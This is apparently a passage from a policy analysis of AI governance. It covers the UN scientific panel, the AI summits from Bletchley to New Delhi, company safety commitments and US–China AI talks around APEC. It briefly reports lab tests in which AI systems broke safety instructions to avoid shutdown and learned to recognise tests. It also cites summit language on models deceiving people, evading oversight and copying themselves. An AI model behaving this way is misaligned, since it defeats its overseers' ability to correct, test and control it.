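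The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The UN selected them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026). Thirteen members come from 11 APEC economies, including two each from the United States and China. Both co-chairs are from APEC economies. Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who also leads the separate International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa is a journalist from the Philippines. The panel summarises evidence and disagreements without recommending particular policies.

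Its first findings are much blunter than anything from APEC or the recent G7 meetings. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published on 1 July 2026, warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Novices might use AI for harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. No reliable way exists to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and in laboratory tests AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes good results harder to trust.

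The panel's findings on oversight support sceptics of voluntary reporting. Developers mostly design their own safety tests, and government experts mainly see the data that companies choose to share. Without independent assessment, the panel wrote, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel has no power to inspect companies or require them to respond. It also found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. APEC's capacity building could help to fill this gap.

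The UN scheduled the findings to be presented to governments at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and plans a full report for 2027 (United Nations, 2026). At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The dialogue, however, cannot impose rules on governments or companies.

The United States has opposed a larger UN role. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China and many American allies voted in favour.

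Under APEC's consensus rule, the American objection would have blocked the appointments. The General Assembly could go ahead by majority vote, which is probably the clearest evidence that decision rules affect what a forum can do about frontier risk. The UN can also publish a warning over American objections, but it needs American cooperation to get independent testers into most of the companies that build frontier models. By the panel's own figures, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025.

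## The AI summits and the US–China talks held alongside APEC

The United States and China both signed a warning about catastrophic harm from AI in November 2023. They did so at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government held the first of four international AI summits. Having both governments in a forum therefore doesn't rule out agreement on frontier risk. But they have not repeated the warning together at any later summit, and their direct talks on AI have produced only a few narrow promises.

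### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Ten of the countries belong to APEC: Australia, Canada, Chile, China, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. New Zealand, another APEC member, joined the declaration in October 2024.

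The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through intentional misuse or because the models fail to act as people intend. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing.

The Bletchley Declaration did not require any government to do anything specific. Its signatories accepted that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances", and the APEC AI Initiative has much the same clause. This wording presumably made it easier for governments at Bletchley to accept a paragraph on catastrophic harm, and APEC's negotiators could have used theirs in the same way.

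China's role in the summit was limited. On the second day, leaders from ten countries and the EU backed a separate statement on testing models, together with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and Singapore among the countries, but not China.

In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on the most detailed description of severe risk from any of the AI summits, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, and that it could evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They planned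 to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

Eleven APEC economies, including the United States, signed the Seoul statement. South Korea co-hosted that summit and hosted APEC 17 months later, when the same eleven adopted an AI plan that does not contain the word "risk". These governments had already addressed severe risk and economic policy in one document, since the Seoul statement also covered small businesses, skills and energy-efficient data centres.

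The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 did not include the thresholds. About 60 countries and organisations signed it, including China, Japan and South Korea. They praised the earlier summits and called for AI to be safe, but the only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was the one to information integrity. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government said the text did too little on national security and lacked practical clarity on global governance.

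At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration published by India. The signatories again included both the United States and China, along with the United Kingdom. They treated secure and trustworthy AI mainly as a condition for public trust and economic benefit, and favoured voluntary measures led by industry. They did not mention weapons or loss of control. During the summit, Michael Kratsios repeated that the United States rejects global governance of AI.

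| Summit | United States | China | Severe risk in the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Catastrophic harm, deliberate or unintentional |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Signed | Attended but did not sign | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | None specified |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | None specified |

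Bletchley is only one case, and both governments may have signed because the declaration required nothing of them, but that is also true of APEC declarations. The sharper change came between Seoul and Paris. Donald Trump returned to the White House then, but France had also planned a broader summit with less emphasis on safety, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from Washington.

Twelve of APEC's 21 economies support the Bletchley text, the Seoul text or both. The other nine are Brunei, Chinese Taipei, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Papua New Guinea, Peru, Russia, Thailand and Viet Nam. Some of them may have no objection, but any one of them could block a similar sentence at APEC even if the United States and China both wanted it.

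Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

### Did companies keep their Seoul promises?

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, including firms from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, according to the UK government. Four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, defining the point at which a severe risk from a model would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

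The commitments went further than the Hiroshima code, which contains no thresholds, but each company set its own thresholds. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, counted 12 of the 20 signatories as having published a framework by the end of 2025, some of them late. The 12 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

Companies have also disputed what the promises require. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing full details of its safety tests. Google said it was meeting the commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped from its own framework a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. No outside body decides whether a company has crossed its own threshold, so the promise to stop is the hardest to check.

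According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories, carried out security reviews before releasing its GLM 5.3 model in stages. Other Chinese developers that never signed have recently begun similar work. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with independent tests of frontier risks, and DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether one of its models could escape human control. Thorbecke also cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to September 2026, apparently by Chinese developers, in which only 3.6% came with a published safety report.

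### The safety report and the testing network

The summits also led to the International AI Safety Report. The British government launched it at Bletchley as a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, according to the UK Parliament's record of a ministerial statement. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to advise on it. Bengio confirmed that the United States, which had supported the first edition, declined to back the second.

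The second edition's main findings concern the same dangers as the Seoul statement:

- **Biological weapons.** In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** Criminals and attackers linked to governments were already using AI in their operations.
- **Loss of control.** The experts judged that current systems could not yet cause it, but were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously.
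- **Testing.** Models were getting better at recognising tests, as the UN panel also found in July.

The finding on loss of control rests mostly on evidence from 2025, so it may already be out of date. Thorbecke reports that a Shanghai safety laboratory tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic building blocks of losing human control were already appearing.

The other continuing work is done by a network of government bodies that test models or develop ways to test them. Governments agreed to form it in Seoul, and it first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Removing "safety" suited the American government, which had already dropped the word from its own institute's name, but the members continued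 to work on testing methods.

Six of the network's ten members are APEC economies: Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The others are the EU, France, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The members have run joint tests to see whether they get comparable results from the same models, including a 2025 exercise on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. APEC members do most of their shared technical work on frontier safety through the network. This supports the argument that APEC can leave testing to specialists, but the network excludes two important APEC members: China, whose companies build some of the leading models, and Chinese Taipei, which makes the chips.

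### Biden and Xi at two APEC summits

Two weeks after Bletchley, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met at an estate in California during the week of the APEC summit in San Francisco. They agreed to hold government talks on AI, which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called a "modest deliverable" because neither side explained what form the talks would take or what they would cover. According to the American account, the two leaders affirmed the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems". The Chinese account was vaguer and listed AI with counter-narcotics and other subjects for cooperation.

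Officials from the two governments held those talks in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi met again during the APEC summit in Lima, Peru. Both governments published accounts saying the leaders had agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The promise was worth having, since a mistaken launch would be about as severe as any harm AI could cause. But it was narrow and included no way to check compliance. A human could keep formal control of the decision and still act on an AI system's false warning of an attack. The promise also did not address terrorists using a commercial model or a developer losing control of one.

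### "Super intelligence" and the incident channel

Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026, and only the third took place at an APEC summit. The first was in Beijing in May. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the "uncertain promise" of the dialogue channels announced there. One contributor, the sociologist Junmin Wang, found almost no progress on science and technology.

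The second meeting, at the White House on 24 September, launched an AI dialogue between the two governments, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). In separate but broadly matching texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two sides said they would exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

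An incident channel could help when one government doesn't know whether the other is responsible for something an AI system has done. For example, if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network without anyone ordering it to, Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened before Beijing treated the break-in as an attack by the US government. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify, or what each side would have to tell the other. Without those details, officials might not use the channel when it mattered.

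The two governments used different names for the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred term, and said both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese text, like Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), kept "AI".

This difference might explain why APEC's leaders mostly avoided the term "AI" in November. If American officials no longer wanted to write "AI" and other members wouldn't accept "super intelligence", a broader term would have been an easy compromise. This is a guess, but it fits the timing. If it's right, the leaders avoided the term more because they disagreed about vocabulary than because they were retreating from safety.

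### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, the day APEC's leaders adopted the Shenzhen Outlook. Officials described the AI part of the meeting in three different ways:

- **China's official account.** The two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination", prevent AI's security risks and keep it "always under human control", in the words quoted by Thorbecke.
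- **Trump.** He told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.
- **Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary.** He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

These accounts are compatible but describe different agreements, since China's covers all AI and Bessent's covers only military use. Bessent's wording shifted between "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and the second phrase would leave smaller operations to machines. China's one line on the AI talks, as Thorbecke quotes it, does not mention military decisions. If Bessent is right, the leaders went further than Biden and Xi had in Lima, where the promise covered only nuclear weapons, although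 both governments published that promise.

The United States and China signed one joint text in Shenzhen, together with Russia. Singh listed its four points, none of which concerned AI: UN reform, oil supplies, official immunities and the principle that nuclear war must never be fought. The September agreement had called for the next AI dialogue that month. Thorbecke wrote that consequential safety talks were supposed to happen alongside the leaders' meeting, but found only one line from China on how they had gone.

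When Trump spoke to all of APEC's leaders, he opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the US and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On the same day, Trump also described joint guardrails with China as necessary. His government seems less opposed to discussing severe risk with China than to discussing global rules.

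Mistrust still limits cooperation between the United States and China. Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. In *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit*, Zhu (2026) expected the technology rivalry to continue despite better relations, citing the new American limits on China's access to advanced chips.

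### Does APEC matter as a venue?

APEC's main contribution to frontier AI safety is arguably that it brings the American and Chinese leaders to the same city. Three of their meetings alongside APEC have touched on AI risk, and one of these produced the only published promise about AI and nuclear weapons. The venue probably helped most in 2023. Relations were poor after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that February, and Xi had not visited the country for six years. A state visit would have been much harder to arrange, but both leaders already had a reason to attend APEC, and neither had to appear to be asking for a meeting.

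The events of 2026 weaken the argument. Trump and Xi created the AI dialogue and the incident channel during a state visit to Washington, and the officials' talks in 2024 had already been held in Geneva. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They don't need APEC when relations are good enough for state visits, and the G20 offers much the same political cover for meeting when relations are bad.

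An annual meeting that both leaders usually attend is still useful, because nobody can predict when the next crisis will come. But this benefit comes from when APEC meets and who attends. Neither the forum nor its other 19 members have any part in what the two leaders discuss. Stan Shih was in Shenzhen as Taiwan's representative when Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI, but Taiwan was not part of that meeting.
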